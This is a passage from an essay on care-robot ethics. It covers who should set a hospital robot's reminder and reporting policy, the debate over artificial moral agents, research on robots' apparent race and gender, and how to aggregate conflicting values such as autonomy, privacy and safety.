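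But the hospital also has its own interests. Some of the literature that Leineweber and colleagues reviewed suggests that robots could cut a care facility's costs, help it attract residents and staff, and monitor how well its employees work. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, reduces payments to hospitals whose heart-failure patients are readmitted too often. Such a hospital gains financially if Helen takes her tablet, and a persuasive robot costs less than a nurse's time. A short-staffed hospital might prefer a robot that reports nothing, because every report would create work. Either policy could happen to suit Helen, but the hospital would have chosen it for its own benefit.

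Helen may not realise that these interests are involved. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a robot works for the person it is talking to, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. The conflict of interests causes little trouble in their example of a vehicle for child patients, which can hold back some of the automatic steering that would keep them clear of obstacles because their therapists want them to learn to steer. The children can know this and still benefit. Helen's robot is different if it chats about her grandchildren and then uses what it has learned to get her to swallow a tablet. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that a robot should sometimes withdraw from a conversation and let the people with a stake in it speak for themselves. If Helen's robot did this, it would leave any persuading to a nurse, with whom she could argue.

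It also matters who within the hospital decides, because a robot can shift power from one profession to another. For *Coordinating Clinical Teams*, Taylor, Lee and colleagues (2019) spent three months working with nurses from five US hospitals on how robots might support their teams. Nurses are well placed to notice when a doctor is doing something unsafe, but they often suffer for saying so. The nurses in the study wanted a robot that could help them "stop the line", meaning halt work that endangers a patient. It might point out that a doctor had skipped a safety checklist, or that someone had contaminated the sterile area around an operation, so that a nurse wouldn't have to. They also imagined a robotic crash cart (the trolley that holds emergency supplies) that would drive itself to the bedside, guide the team through a resuscitation and open the right drawers.

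These were the nurses' ideas for future robots, and no robot in the study halted a real procedure. Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) have since tested a robotic crash cart in resuscitation scenarios, comparing spoken and unspoken guidance with an ordinary cart. But that robot helped people find supplies, which is much less likely to upset a surgeon than halting a procedure. The evidence is better that machines can change a team's hierarchy without anyone planning it. Taylor and colleagues cite research on surgical robots, which found that the rest of the team gained autonomy because the surgeon operates the robot from a position apart from them.

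The nurses thought of their robot as a neutral third party. It would probably seem more neutral than a junior nurse, but it would enforce rules that somebody had chosen, and the researchers had set out to empower nurses. Managers could use the same cameras to check on the nurses. Even the handling of Helen's tablet affects the balance of power between professions. If the robot reports her refusal to a nurse, the nurse can decide whether it can wait until morning, but the nurse loses that decision if the robot reports directly to the doctor. A hospital that lets only its managers or only its doctors write the reporting policy is therefore letting one group decide how much power the others have.

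### Society

Most of the people a robot affects did not choose its maker, and many had little choice of hospital. This suggests that the public should set the rules, although members of the public also disagree about how to treat someone like Helen.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that people can settle on fair principles without agreeing about morality. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, starts from the fact that reasonable people hold different moral beliefs. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else, and building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept despite their differences, and considers three ways to find them:

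- **Overlapping consensus.** People support the same principle for different reasons. One person might oppose forcing a tablet on Helen because she considers the human body sacred, and another because patients who fear force will avoid hospitals. Gabriel's main example of such a consensus is human rights.
- **The veil of ignorance.** In this thought experiment, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, people choose rules without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. They might turn out to be Helen, her nurse, or a patient in the next bed who is too confused to understand the risk.
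- **Democratic endorsement.** People discuss and vote on the principles. Gabriel argues that this can give the result a legitimacy that the other two methods lack, because people have actually approved it.

These methods work best for the most basic rules. People with very different beliefs would probably agree that the robot must not hide the tablet in Helen's food, but they may disagree about whether it can ask her twice. Gabriel concedes that rights against interference are widely accepted but don't settle what to do in many situations. He also cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents agreed on five principles, but the agreement was partly just in wording, like the agreement on values for care robots. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

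The veil of ignorance doesn't settle whether the robot should give a second reminder either. Even without knowing which patient they would be, someone who fears suffocation more than nagging would choose a persistent robot, and someone who values being left alone would not. Rawls intended the veil to hide these preferences too, but then it is hard to see how anyone behind it could decide.

Few people would want to vote on a rule about water tablets. Gabriel draws on a proposal by the researcher Mahendra Prasad to divide an AI's rules into tiers. People could delegate the rules for low-level tasks, while the rules that set the system's basic goals and behaviour would need much stronger public endorsement. On this view, the public should decide whether robots may deceive patients for their own good, and leave others to decide how many minutes a robot waits at a bedside.

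People making a collective decision must also answer three questions that Baum sets out: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Suppose a ward asks 20 patients, 20 relatives and 20 staff whether the robot should tell a nurse about every refusal. Six patients, 15 relatives and 16 staff say yes, which is a majority of the whole group but a minority of the patients.

The ward can justify each of three ways of counting the same answers, but the result depends on which one it chooses. If it counts only the patients' answers, no wins by 14 to 6. If it counts everyone's answers equally, yes wins by 37 to 23. If it decides that patients have the most at stake and counts each of their answers three times, no wins by 51 to 49.

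How values are measured can also change the result. Patients might say in a survey that they want persistent robots, then tell a robot to go away when it persists. Baum gives a similar example of an environmentalist who drives fast. Observing her behaviour would teach a self-driving car to speed, while asking her how cars should be driven would teach it to save energy, and either could be taken as her real view.

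The ward can't avoid these choices by voting on them, because it would first have to decide who could vote. It could also use them to bias the result. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum describes how designers could do this by counting only their allies or asking loaded questions. For example, a manager who wanted the robot to report every refusal could ask, "Should the robot let patients come to harm without telling anyone?" Baum concludes that judging such manipulation requires an ethical standard that can't come from the collective decision itself.

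#### What if the majority is prejudiced?

A fair vote can still produce an unjust rule. For example, the public might support a robot that puts more pressure on patients with alcohol problems, believing that these patients caused their own illness and can't be trusted to look after their health. Baum warns that giving everyone one vote can let a majority tyrannise a minority. Excluding prejudiced people would not solve this, because somebody would have to decide who was prejudiced. Baum notes that ideas about madness, which people have used to justify excluding others, have changed dramatically over time.

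A better answer is to protect some rules from majority vote. If patients have a right to equal treatment, a hospital cannot make its robot treat drinkers worse because most people approve. However, legislators and judges define these rights, and this small group may share the prejudices of their time. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier generations accepted serious injustices. Rights will sometimes be wrong or arrive late, but patients who are outvoted can still appeal to them.

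### The patient

The philosopher Jason Millar would give patients much more control. His main example is an implanted defibrillator, a device that can shock a failing heart back into rhythm. A patient near death may not want to be resuscitated, but the device will try to resuscitate her as long as it is switched on. Millar calls such a device a moral proxy because its setting settles a moral question on somebody's behalf, as a relative does when making decisions for an unconscious patient.

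Medical ethics expects a human proxy to convey what the patient would want, whatever the proxy would prefer. Millar applies the same standard to devices. If the engineers' choice determines what a device does, the device acts as their proxy, and they are treating the patient paternalistically. This is true even if they happen to choose what the patient would have chosen, because nobody asked the patient. Designers should therefore explain which settings have moral consequences and let patients choose those settings explicitly.

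On this view, Helen should decide what happens when she refuses a tablet, preferably before she first refuses one. She might want a second reminder because she knows she is forgetful, or want a nurse told only if her breathing gets worse. A robot that reports her against her instructions is acting as the hospital's proxy. Patients may choose badly, but Millar doubts that a device should protect competent people from their own deliberate decisions. He does accept that it should guard against accidental changes to its settings.

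#### Does it matter who owns the robot?

Some people think a patient's say over a care robot should depend on whether she owns it. In 2015, the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked about two invented patients. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. She is too frail to fetch a drink herself, so she tells her care robot to bring her one. Jack, 42, is severely obese and has had a stroke, and he asks his robot for junk food against medical advice.

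Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll that drew 325 responses. More than three quarters of respondents said a robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else did. Almost half of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey switched to "never" if it belonged to somebody else. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

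An online poll by a robot-ethics group is a poor guide to what the general public thinks, but its inconsistent results may mean that people were using ownership to stand for other things that matter, such as who agreed to what or who would be responsible if Emma fell ill. Ownership alone is a bad basis for authority over a patient, because hospital patients almost never own the robots that visit them. Relying on it would also give Emma more control over her life if she could afford a robot than if a charity lent her one.

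Emma's request also differs from Helen's refusal because Emma wants the robot to help her do something harmful, whereas Helen wants it to leave her alone. A nurse can decline to pour whisky for a patient without taking away her right to refuse treatment. So someone who would never let the robot bring Emma a drink can consistently let Helen skip her tablet. One respondent suggested that the patient and doctor go through the robot's programming together. This would suit both women, as long as the doctor didn't treat the meeting as another chance to persuade them.

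#### When the patient cannot decide alone

Helen understands her situation, but many patients do not. If an infection left her confused that night, her "no" might not reflect what she wanted. England's Mental Capacity Act requires staff to presume that an adult can make a decision unless there is evidence otherwise, and an unwise choice is not enough evidence. A robot that treated refusal as a sign of confusion would reverse this presumption. If a robot noticed that Helen no longer knew where she was, it should call someone who could assess her. Until then, her earlier instructions would be the best guide available, although people change their minds in hospital, and under Millar's account of consent they may do so at any time.

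Some developers would rather have a robot learn a patient's wishes by watching her than by following instructions. Gabriel gives several reasons for caution. Different goals can explain the same behaviour, so three missed tablets might mean that Helen hates reminders, feels sick or can't open the packet. Watching her on ordinary days also reveals little about what she would want in an emergency. And people who have had few opportunities often learn to want less, so a robot that learned this way would mistake a care-home resident who had given up complaining for a satisfied one.

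Decisions also affect people other than the user. Millar extends his argument to a self-driving car that must either hit a child who has fallen in front of a tunnel or swerve and kill its owner. He thinks the owner should choose the setting in advance, because the owner's life is at risk and the manufacturer's is not. But the child's life is also at risk, and the child has no say. Baum makes a related objection to cars that learn only from their occupants, since other people breathe the exhaust. Helen's refusal mainly affects her, but if she had infectious tuberculosis and stopped taking her drugs, the other patients would also have a claim, and the hospital would have to represent them.

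Finally, making choices takes effort. A woman who has just arrived by ambulance doesn't want to answer 40 questions about a robot. Many patients would accept the defaults, which would hand the decision back to whoever set them. Asking only a few questions would help, especially if patients could change their answers later by telling the robot or a nurse. Helen might need only two: "Do you want me to remind you again if you say no?" and "Is there anyone outside the hospital I may talk to about your care?"

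### Should robots make moral decisions at all?

All of these proposals assume that the robot will carry out somebody's moral decision, but some ethicists think it should not have a moral role at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe, who developed the care-based design framework, and Scott Robbins examine the case for building "artificial moral agents", which they define as robots that reason about moral questions without a person's input at the time. They conclude that nobody should develop such robots commercially until supporters offer better reasons for building them.

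Their argument depends on the difference between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home can comfort or hurt people, but its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system on which lives depend, listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when it detects speech and breathing patterns associated with a heart attack. The operator then makes the moral decision about what to do.

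Supporters of moral machines reply that robots will cause harm if they can't recognise a moral problem. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as the guard over a lawnmower's blades, or by restricting where people use them. They say a hospital can keep a robot off a ward if it is too unpredictable to be used there. They also worry that calling a robot "moral" will lead patients to believe it cares about them.

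On this view, Helen's robot should deliver its reminder and pass any refusal to a nurse. This has clear advantages, since the nurse can ask why Helen refused and offer to change the timing. But the robot's design still involves a moral choice, because someone has to decide that it should always tell a nurse, which puts safety above privacy. The proposal is also harder to follow now than it was in 2018. A robot that converses through a language model will reply when Helen says she would rather sleep, and its reply may well be persuasive. To prevent this, its makers would have to restrict what it can say after a refusal, perhaps to one fixed sentence.

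Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend building some artificial moral agents. They use a scale that the philosopher James Moor devised:

1. Some machines simply have moral effects, like a kettle that can burn you.
2. Others behave acceptably because of how people designed them. A cash machine gives you the right money without any representation of honesty.
3. A more advanced machine represents moral considerations explicitly and uses them to choose its actions.
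4. A full moral agent would also have consciousness and free will.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan read van Wynsberghe and Robbins as demanding that developers stop at the second level. Formosa and Ryan would allow machines at the third, starting with ones that handle moral problems in a single area. For example, a medicine robot might weigh the danger of a missed dose against the patient's wish for privacy, and so report a skipped heart drug but not a skipped vitamin. This would be more considerate than reporting every missed dose, and the robot could adapt to cases nobody had listed.

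Ethical disagreement is a problem for such a robot. Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree about a good deal, and that medicine in particular has principles with broad support. The machine ethicists Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) also answered van Wynsberghe and Robbins. They define artificial moral agents to include both machines designed to avoid unethical consequences and machines designed to behave ethically. A robot that merely follows a good fixed rule qualifies under this definition, so part of the dispute is about how to define the term.

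The more important disagreement is about judgement in particular cases. Formosa and Ryan are right that a fixed rule can be crude, but a robot that weighs privacy against danger needs weights, which might come from engineers, experts or members of the public whose judgements served as training data. Giving the robot more discretion makes it harder to see whose values it is applying. For Helen's tablet, a short list of medicines that nurses must know about, which Helen could read herself, would achieve most of the benefit of that discretion.

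### Dividing the decisions

Developers, institutions, society and users each have a good claim to only some of the decisions, so it makes sense to divide the authority among them. The following division gives each decision to whoever has the relevant knowledge or the most at stake, and sets a few limits that none of them can change.

| Type of decision | Who should have the final say | What this means for Helen |
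|---|---|---|
| What no robot may do to a patient | The public, through law | The robot may not force, trick or threaten her, or put more pressure on some groups than on others |
| What the robot can do reliably | The maker, subject to outside testing | It must recognise a refusal, and must not discuss drugs if it gets the facts wrong |
| What the care team needs to know | The hospital, with nurses, doctors and patients involved | A nurse hears about missed heart medicine, and Helen knows this in advance |
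| How the robot deals with her | Helen | She chooses whether it asks again, explains the risk or leaves, and whether it may tell her daughter |
| Whether she is able to decide | A qualified clinician | Someone assesses her in person if she seems confused |

Under this division, the robot would accept Helen's refusal, tell her that it will let the nurse know, and leave, unless she had asked for a second reminder. The nurse could then talk to her, and Helen could still say no.

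Millar might object that this overrides a patient who wanted her refusal kept secret. It does, so the justification has to be narrow. Her doctors are adjusting the dose assuming she takes the drug, so hiding her refusal could lead them to harm her, while reporting it doesn't force her to take anything. This reasoning applies to a heart drug in hospital but not to a vitamin pill, and it is weaker for someone at home, where Draper and Sorell defended a patient's freedom to fib to her nurse. The hospital should therefore list the medicines it needs to know about rather than give the robot general permission to report refusals.

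Someone also has to decide which type each decision belongs to, which is a harder problem. A hospital that wanted more persuasion could call a fifth reminder a clinical matter and take the choice away from Helen. One protection is to require anyone who wants to take a decision away from the patient to prove that it seriously affects other people, that the care team cannot treat her safely without it, or that she cannot make it herself. A fifth reminder would fail all three tests. People will still dispute some cases, such as a refusal that leaves one nurse looking after a patient in crisis while 20 others wait.

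The division also depends on the maker leaving these settings adjustable. The hospital would have to insist on that before buying, because it has little leverage afterward.

Sharing authority also makes it easier to avoid blame, whereas a single decision-maker would be easy to identify. If the robot pesters Helen until she cries, the maker can point to the hospital's settings, the hospital to the maker's software, and both to the form she signed on arrival. But whoever chooses a setting doesn't have to be the one who answers to the patient for it. The hospital brought the robot to Helen's bed, so the hospital should answer to her for what the robot does there and take up any software fault with the maker.

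## Should patients be able to choose a robot's apparent race, gender or culture?

Helen's choice about reminders mostly affects her, but some requests also affect other people. A patient might ask for a robot that looks White, sounds like a woman or behaves like someone from his own culture. Such a robot could help him accept care, but providing it could also demean a nurse he has turned away. Dane Leigh Gogoshin, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, argues that public healthcare should keep such traits out of its robots even when patients want them. How much this matters in practice depends on whether people see race and gender in machines.

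### Do people see race and gender in robots?

*Robots and racism* (Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2018) adapted a test psychologists use to study automatic prejudice. Participants play a police officer who must decide whether to shoot a figure that appears on the screen for a split second, holding either a gun or something harmless. In earlier studies, Americans were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black and quicker to hold fire on an unarmed man if he was White. Bartneck's team added pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, recoloured with human skin tones, and the American players showed the same bias towards the robots. Bartneck says in an interview in *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors* (Ackerman, 2018) that when the researchers asked participants what race the robots were, only 11% chose "does not apply".

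Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (*Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, 2018) objected that Bartneck's study had prompted people to think about race by asking about Black and White Americans before the game. In their own experiment, which left out such questions, 198 people watched videos of a small black or white robot acting happy or angry and named the emotion. The robot's colour made no significant difference to their answers. This result doesn't refute Bartneck's, because naming an emotion without time pressure is very different from deciding in an instant whether to shoot.

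Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, answered the objection more directly by removing the human figures and asking about race only after the game. The 106 players still took an average of 5 to 8 milliseconds longer to hold fire when an unarmed robot was dark, although they shot armed robots of both colours equally fast. When the researchers added brown robots and recruited 312 new players, the overall bias was no longer statistically significant. Addison and colleagues suggest that a wider range of robots might reduce prejudice, but the evidence is weak because the result was close to the usual threshold for significance and players were still slower to hold fire on the dark version of one of the three robot models.

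In a more recent experiment, He, Zhang and Barfield (*From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, 2025) showed 421 Americans four workplaces with no people in them, including a hospital and a building site, and asked which of six robots, identical except for colour, they would assign to each. For the hospital, 27.9% chose the robot with the lightest skin tone, 4.3% chose the darkest, and 45% chose silver or teal instead of a skin tone. For the building site, 8.8% chose the lightest and 19% the darkest. White participants were the least likely to pick the lightest robot for the hospital (17.1%) and Asian participants the most likely (37.9%), so a preference for robots that look like oneself doesn't fully explain the choices.

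In a second experiment, with 617 people, the scenes included a human professional. In the hospital, the light robot was more popular when that professional was White than when the professional was Latino.

Participants rarely mentioned race when they explained their choices. He, Zhang and Barfield (2026), in *Why That Robot?*, sorted 4,146 explanations from the two experiments and found that only 1.2% were mainly about identity or social group. Some people said white looked cleaner in a hospital or would show contamination. These reasons may be sincere and even sensible, but hygiene can't explain why a picture of a White professional would make a light robot more popular.

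*Robotics has a race problem* (Sparrow, 2019) cites research that found people are also quick to see robots as male or female, and that this affects how they relate to them. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*, however, describes a 2022 study in which Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban varied a humanoid robot's skin tone and its stereotypically male or female traits. Both had "scant influence", and people seemed to stereotype the robot as a robot. Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who watches people meet real robots in Europe and Asia, told the magazine that race has not been a significant factor in his fieldwork. He doubts that findings from American online experiments apply elsewhere.

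The experiments make it likely that some people, at least in the United States, respond to a robot's colour as they would to a person's race. But the participants looked at pictures and videos online, and none of them needed the robot's help. A patient who depends on a robot might care either more or less about its colour than they did.

### Gogoshin's argument

Gogoshin (2024), in *Patient Preferences Concerning Humanoid Features in Healthcare Robots*, starts from van Wynsberghe's care values and considers public clinics in culturally diverse Western societies. The argument goes roughly as follows:

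1. Healthcare aims to improve patients' well-being, and its first priority is their therapeutic needs, such as treatment that improves their health or lengthens their lives.
2. A healthcare system has to satisfy a preference only if treatment depends on it.
3. Nobody can work out from first principles which preferences these are. Staff discover them when a patient cannot go on with treatment, and robot designers would need data from many patients.
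4. Staff can usually meet the same need in several ways, depending on the resources they have.
5. A robot is a tool for solving a particular problem. It needs humanlike features only if the task requires patients to accept it socially, and if their acceptance depends on those features.
6. Even then, the hospital must weigh the benefit to the patient against harm to other people.

Gogoshin illustrates the second step with an imaginary man, Patient S, who has a spinal injury and wants to bathe in private. If helpers in the bathroom upset him but his therapy still works, the hospital has met his therapeutic need. If he becomes too distressed to take part in therapy, his privacy counts as a need, and a bathing robot might be a good way to meet it.

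In Gogoshin's harder version of the case, S belongs to an Asian community in an English-speaking country and strongly prefers Asian staff. The hospital employs Asian nurses, but none of them work with him, and he refuses care from anyone else, so his therapy stops. Gogoshin assumes that his attitude is morally objectionable, but still concludes that the hospital should accommodate it, for example by reassigning staff, if it can do so without causing new ethical harms or giving other patients worse care.

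It might seem to follow that the hospital should give S an Asian-looking robot. Gogoshin thinks not, because several costs together outweigh the benefit:

- **Resources.** Researchers would have to study patients' preferences again whenever a new robotic therapy appeared. A robot with one set of features might also be useless to patients who wanted another.
- **Equality.** Only common preferences would be worth designing for, so patients who held them would get better service than everyone else. A diverse fleet wouldn't solve this, because most patients might choose the same kind of robot.
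- **Dignity.** A patient who rejects an available nurse for a robot with the "right" features demeans the nurse, and Gogoshin thinks that acting on a prejudice in public also undermines the patient's own dignity. A hospital that stocked such robots would share the blame.

The argument about resources is strongest for a robot's face and body, which are expensive to change, and much weaker for its voice or name, which a hospital can often change in software.

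The argument about dignity is limited for a different reason: the insult doesn't depend on what the robot looks like. If S turns away a White nurse and the hospital sends a plain grey robot instead, the nurse has still lost the work because of her race. So even if robots have no racial features, a hospital still needs a policy on patients who reject its staff, and that policy should ensure that robots don't become a convenient way to avoid discussing the rejection with the patient.

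### Requests that do not come from prejudice

Gogoshin mostly assumes that these preferences are morally suspect, but some patients may have good reasons for them. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who worked with Bartneck on the 2018 experiments, points out that race affects how much people trust each other and how satisfied they are when they talk. In *Do robots have race?* (2019), he imagines a medical practice whose patients are mostly African American, and expects a robot that people see as White to get quite different results there from one they see as Black. A patient whose pain White doctors have dismissed might want a Black doctor because she expects to be believed, not because she thinks White people are inferior.

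Gogoshin's test could accommodate this patient if evidence showed that her treatment depended on the robot's appearance. However, a robot's colour is a poor substitute for a Black doctor, who may understand her experience. She can't tell from a brown plastic shell whether the software will underestimate her pain, and the colour could lead her to trust the robot more than she should. Before changing the robot's appearance, the hospital should test whether the robot understands Black patients as well as White ones, and offer her a person she trusts.

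Gender raises a different problem. Suppose a woman who has just had a hip operation needs help washing and asks for a robot that seems female. She may have religious reasons, or a man may once have assaulted her. Hospitals often try to find a female carer for such patients, and few people would call the request sexist, because she wants privacy and isn't claiming that men are worse carers. Gogoshin's reasons for excluding gendered features are weak in this case, since the request insults nobody and a second voice costs little. If she would otherwise go unwashed and risk infection, her request also passes Gogoshin's test for therapeutic need.

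But a female voice may not give her what she wants. If she doesn't want a man to see her undressed, who can see through the robot's camera matters more than its voice. If a man were operating the robot remotely, a female voice would deceive her about who was watching. The hospital should offer her a female carer or a way to wash alone, and tell her who, if anyone, can watch. If she would still be more comfortable with a female voice, it would be unfair to refuse. But the hospital should not make a female voice the default for all washing, since that would reinforce the idea that intimate care is women's work.

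### Can a robot be neutral?

Gogoshin raises the possibility that most patients would accept a robot with very few human features, none of which suggest a race or gender. Most humanoid robots don't fit that description. In *Robotics has a race problem*, Sparrow found that 82 of 125 humanoid robots in a research database were entirely or almost entirely white, another eight were mostly white, and only three were mainly black or brown.

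Designers may not have been thinking about race when they made robots white. Several companies told Ackerman's magazine, IEEE Spectrum, that they chose the color for their home robots because it goes with people's furniture. Sparrow replies that designers' intentions don't determine how other people see a robot. He adds that European thinking about race has long treated White bodies as the standard human body and everyone else as a variation on it. A White patient may therefore see no race in a white robot, while a Black patient may see yet another White figure in a position of trust. A hospital that called this robot neutral would be assuming that all patients see it as the majority does.

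Bartneck proposes building robots that reflect the diversity of their communities. Sparrow sees a problem with this too, because robots exist to serve people. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In 1930, the American company Westinghouse exhibited a robot called Rastus that had black rubber skin and played a Black servant. A dark-skinned robot that fetches water and takes orders could bring back that image, while a fleet of white robots leaves Black people out. The only way out Sparrow sees is to build robots that people struggle to assign a race to, either by making them colours such as blue or green or by making them look much less human.

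*Race and AI* (2021) also suggests avoiding humanlike machines, and discusses two other responses: openly criticising the racial roles that people assign to machines, and representing powerful AI as non-White. Representing AI this way may work better in films than on a ward, where even a robot that gives medical advice mostly does what people ask.

Hospitals can only partly adopt Sparrow's solution. People might see silver robots as White, and might see a humanoid servant of any other colour as Black or Brown. A robot's accent, name and job can also suggest a race. A robotic seal such as Paro largely avoids the problem, because people don't normally assign races to animals, but it can't do jobs that require speech, such as explaining a prescription. Any robot that talks must use a language and an accent, which will sound ordinary to some patients and foreign to others.

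### Robots that adapt to a patient's culture

Since a robot's manner can't be neutral, some researchers adapt it to each patient. Gogoshin's argument is about physical attributes associated with race, culture and gender, so it doesn't rule out a robot that looks the same to everyone but greets people differently. The CARESSES project, run by researchers in Europe and Japan, built software to do this on Pepper, a white humanoid robot.

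*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of the robot. The adapted version had information on whether a resident identified as English, Indian or Japanese, and started with what people from that culture were likely to enjoy. It might wave to an English resident and talk about football, Hollywood films or the Second World War. The limited version had no information on the resident's culture, so it might bow to the same person and ask about sumo wrestling. Both versions learned residents' individual tastes over time, but only the adapted one would infer from a resident's liking for sumo that she might enjoy other parts of Japanese culture.

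Thirty-three residents of care homes in England and Japan completed the trial: 15 English, 15 Indian and three Japanese. Some had one of the two robots for up to 18 hours over two weeks, while the rest received their usual care. Emotional well-being changed significantly more favourably among residents with the adapted robot than among those without a robot. Loneliness scores improved slightly among residents with robots, but the difference was not significant.

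These comparisons don't show that cultural adaptation caused the benefit. When Papadopoulos and colleagues combined the two robot groups, those residents also did better than residents without a robot, so company or novelty may explain much of the improvement. The participants were also unusually willing, since only 35 of the 99 eligible residents began the trial.

The main ethical risk is stereotyping. An English resident may dislike football and have painful memories of the war, and someone who grew up in Mumbai may prefer Verdi to Bollywood. The trial's registration, in Veeva's *caresses testing and evaluation phases*, shows that the project tried to reduce this risk by treating a cultural habit as more or less likely for each person. This is better than assuming everyone shares it. However, a guess that suits most people in a group will keep being wrong for the same minority, who may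 have to correct every new robot they meet.

A robot could often ask residents what they like to talk about, which requires no assumptions about what English people are like and fits the emphasis on individuality in the nursing home Zhong and Schmiedel studied. Cultural knowledge is more useful for things that people find awkward to request, such as not shaking hands or not being interrupted at prayer. Even then, the robot should rely on what residents say about themselves, as CARESSES did, and not guess their culture from their name or skin colour.

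Knowing about a person's background can also help a robot avoid causing distress. For *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment*, Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues (2026) held focus groups about robots that would assess the well-being of children aged 8 to 11. They spoke with parents and professionals who support children with a language disorder or children whose families have experienced forced migration. For the children from displaced families, participants stressed language, culture, trust and the experience of displacement. For example, a robot that asks a child to describe her home could upset a girl who has lost hers, but it can learn to avoid that question without looking like her.

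### Robots that reduce bias between people

*Social robotics and the modulation of social perception and bias* (Skewes, Amodio and Seibt, 2019) discusses using robots to study and reduce implicit bias, meaning prejudice that affects people's judgements without their intending it. The paper proposes "fair proxy communication", in which people communicate through a robot that hides cues to their identity, such as their race or gender. For example, a specialist might hear a patient describe her pain through a robot and judge how serious it was without knowing whether she was Black or White. This robot would remove signals that might mislead the listener, unlike Arkin's mediator for people with Parkinson's disease, which would add signals that a patient's face can't give.

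Hiding a patient's identity from doctors would be hard in much of medicine, because they need to examine patients. It has the same drawbacks as withholding that identity from a language model, and it doesn't help the patient when the same specialist later meets her face to face. The method would be more useful for decisions that don't require an examination, such as a panel's ruling on a patient's complaint. Patients should be free to decline it, since some want others to know who they are when they describe what happened to them.

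A more ambitious idea is to design robots that change people's attitudes. Fossa (2022), in *Social Robotics as Moral Education?*, notes that designers build in cues that trigger widespread biased expectations, and considers whether design could fight discrimination instead. A hospital could try this by sending S a robot that didn't look Asian. But S came for spinal treatment and can't easily leave, so it would be wrong to use his therapy to improve his character. The hospital can still avoid reinforcing stereotypes, for instance by not giving all its reception robots female voices and all its security robots male ones.

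### Public hospitals and private homes

Gogoshin's conclusion about race is right for public hospitals. A hospital should not let patients choose a robot's apparent race, because there is little evidence that treatment depends on it, the same robots have to serve other patients, and staff would have to work in a place that lets people choose their helpers by race. The hospital should prefer robots that don't look very human and aren't coloured like skin. If a patient's treatment would fail without someone of a particular race, the clinical team should deal with that case individually.

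The conclusion goes too far if it also rules out a female voice for a woman who needs help washing, or stops patients from choosing the robot's language, how it greets them and what it calls them. Patients should also be able to choose an accent they find easy to understand, even though it may suggest an ethnicity.

People should have much more freedom in a private home, where only one household uses the robot and nobody has to watch strangers choose between races. Gogoshin accepts that these traits may be less of a problem at home, although she thinks public home care should presumably remain consistent with the health service's values. A man who wants his robot to look like his own family and speak with the accent of his childhood harms nobody, whether he owns the robot or borrows it. A health service that lends out robots could reasonably decline to pay for a range of skin tones but let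 people choose the name, voice and clothes.

Care homes are both homes and workplaces. A resident should have wide freedom to choose the apparent identity of a robot that only she uses in her own room, while a robot in the shared lounge should follow the same rules as one in a hospital. In either case, she should not be able to use her choice of robot to turn away carers because of their race.

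## How can conflicting values be turned into rules a robot follows?

Even when it is clear who may choose a robot's settings, someone still has to turn values such as "respect her privacy" and "keep her safe" into instructions the robot can follow when those values conflict. A vote on which value matters most may not settle the question, because there may be no majority.

### A vote without a winner

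On an invented hospital ward, patients, nurses and relatives vote on what a robot should put first when it hears a patient moving about at night. If it puts autonomy first, it does whatever the patient tells it to. If it puts privacy first, it keeps its camera off and tells nobody. If it puts safety first, it goes in to check on her and calls a nurse. Each group has one vote and ranks the three values:

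| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Autonomy | Privacy | Safety |
| Nurses | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy |
| Relatives | Privacy | Safety | Autonomy |

The ward then compares the values two at a time:

- Autonomy beats privacy, because patients and nurses both rank it higher.
- Privacy beats safety, because patients and relatives both rank it higher.
- Safety beats autonomy, because nurses and relatives both rank it higher.

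Whichever value the ward chooses, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. This is called Condorcet's paradox, after the 18th-century French thinker who described it, and it can happen even though each group's own ranking is consistent.

Other ways of counting the votes don't help much. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, the values tie at three points each. If the ward votes in rounds, the order of the rounds determines the result. A manager who wanted safety to win could hold the vote between autonomy and privacy first, then put the winner, autonomy, up against safety. Giving the patients three votes would break the deadlock, but only because they would then outvote the other two groups on everything.

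Discussion might help more. *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which people explain the values behind their rankings, discuss them and then rank the options again. If the relatives listened to the patients and moved autonomy above safety, autonomy would beat both of the other values. But the relatives might not change their minds, and Dignum and colleagues warn that a result people accept can still be morally wrong. They also say that in practice a programmer often decides, sometimes just by listing the robot's possible plans in order in a file.

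The vote also requires people to give a single ranking of values, which they may not want the robot to follow. A nurse who ranks safety first probably doesn't want the robot to film every shower, and a patient who ranks it last still wants help if she stops breathing. People's priorities depend on the situation, so most techniques for building values into robots try to avoid a single ranking. Baum's questions about whose values count and how to combine them still apply to all of these techniques.

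### Learning from ethicists' judgements

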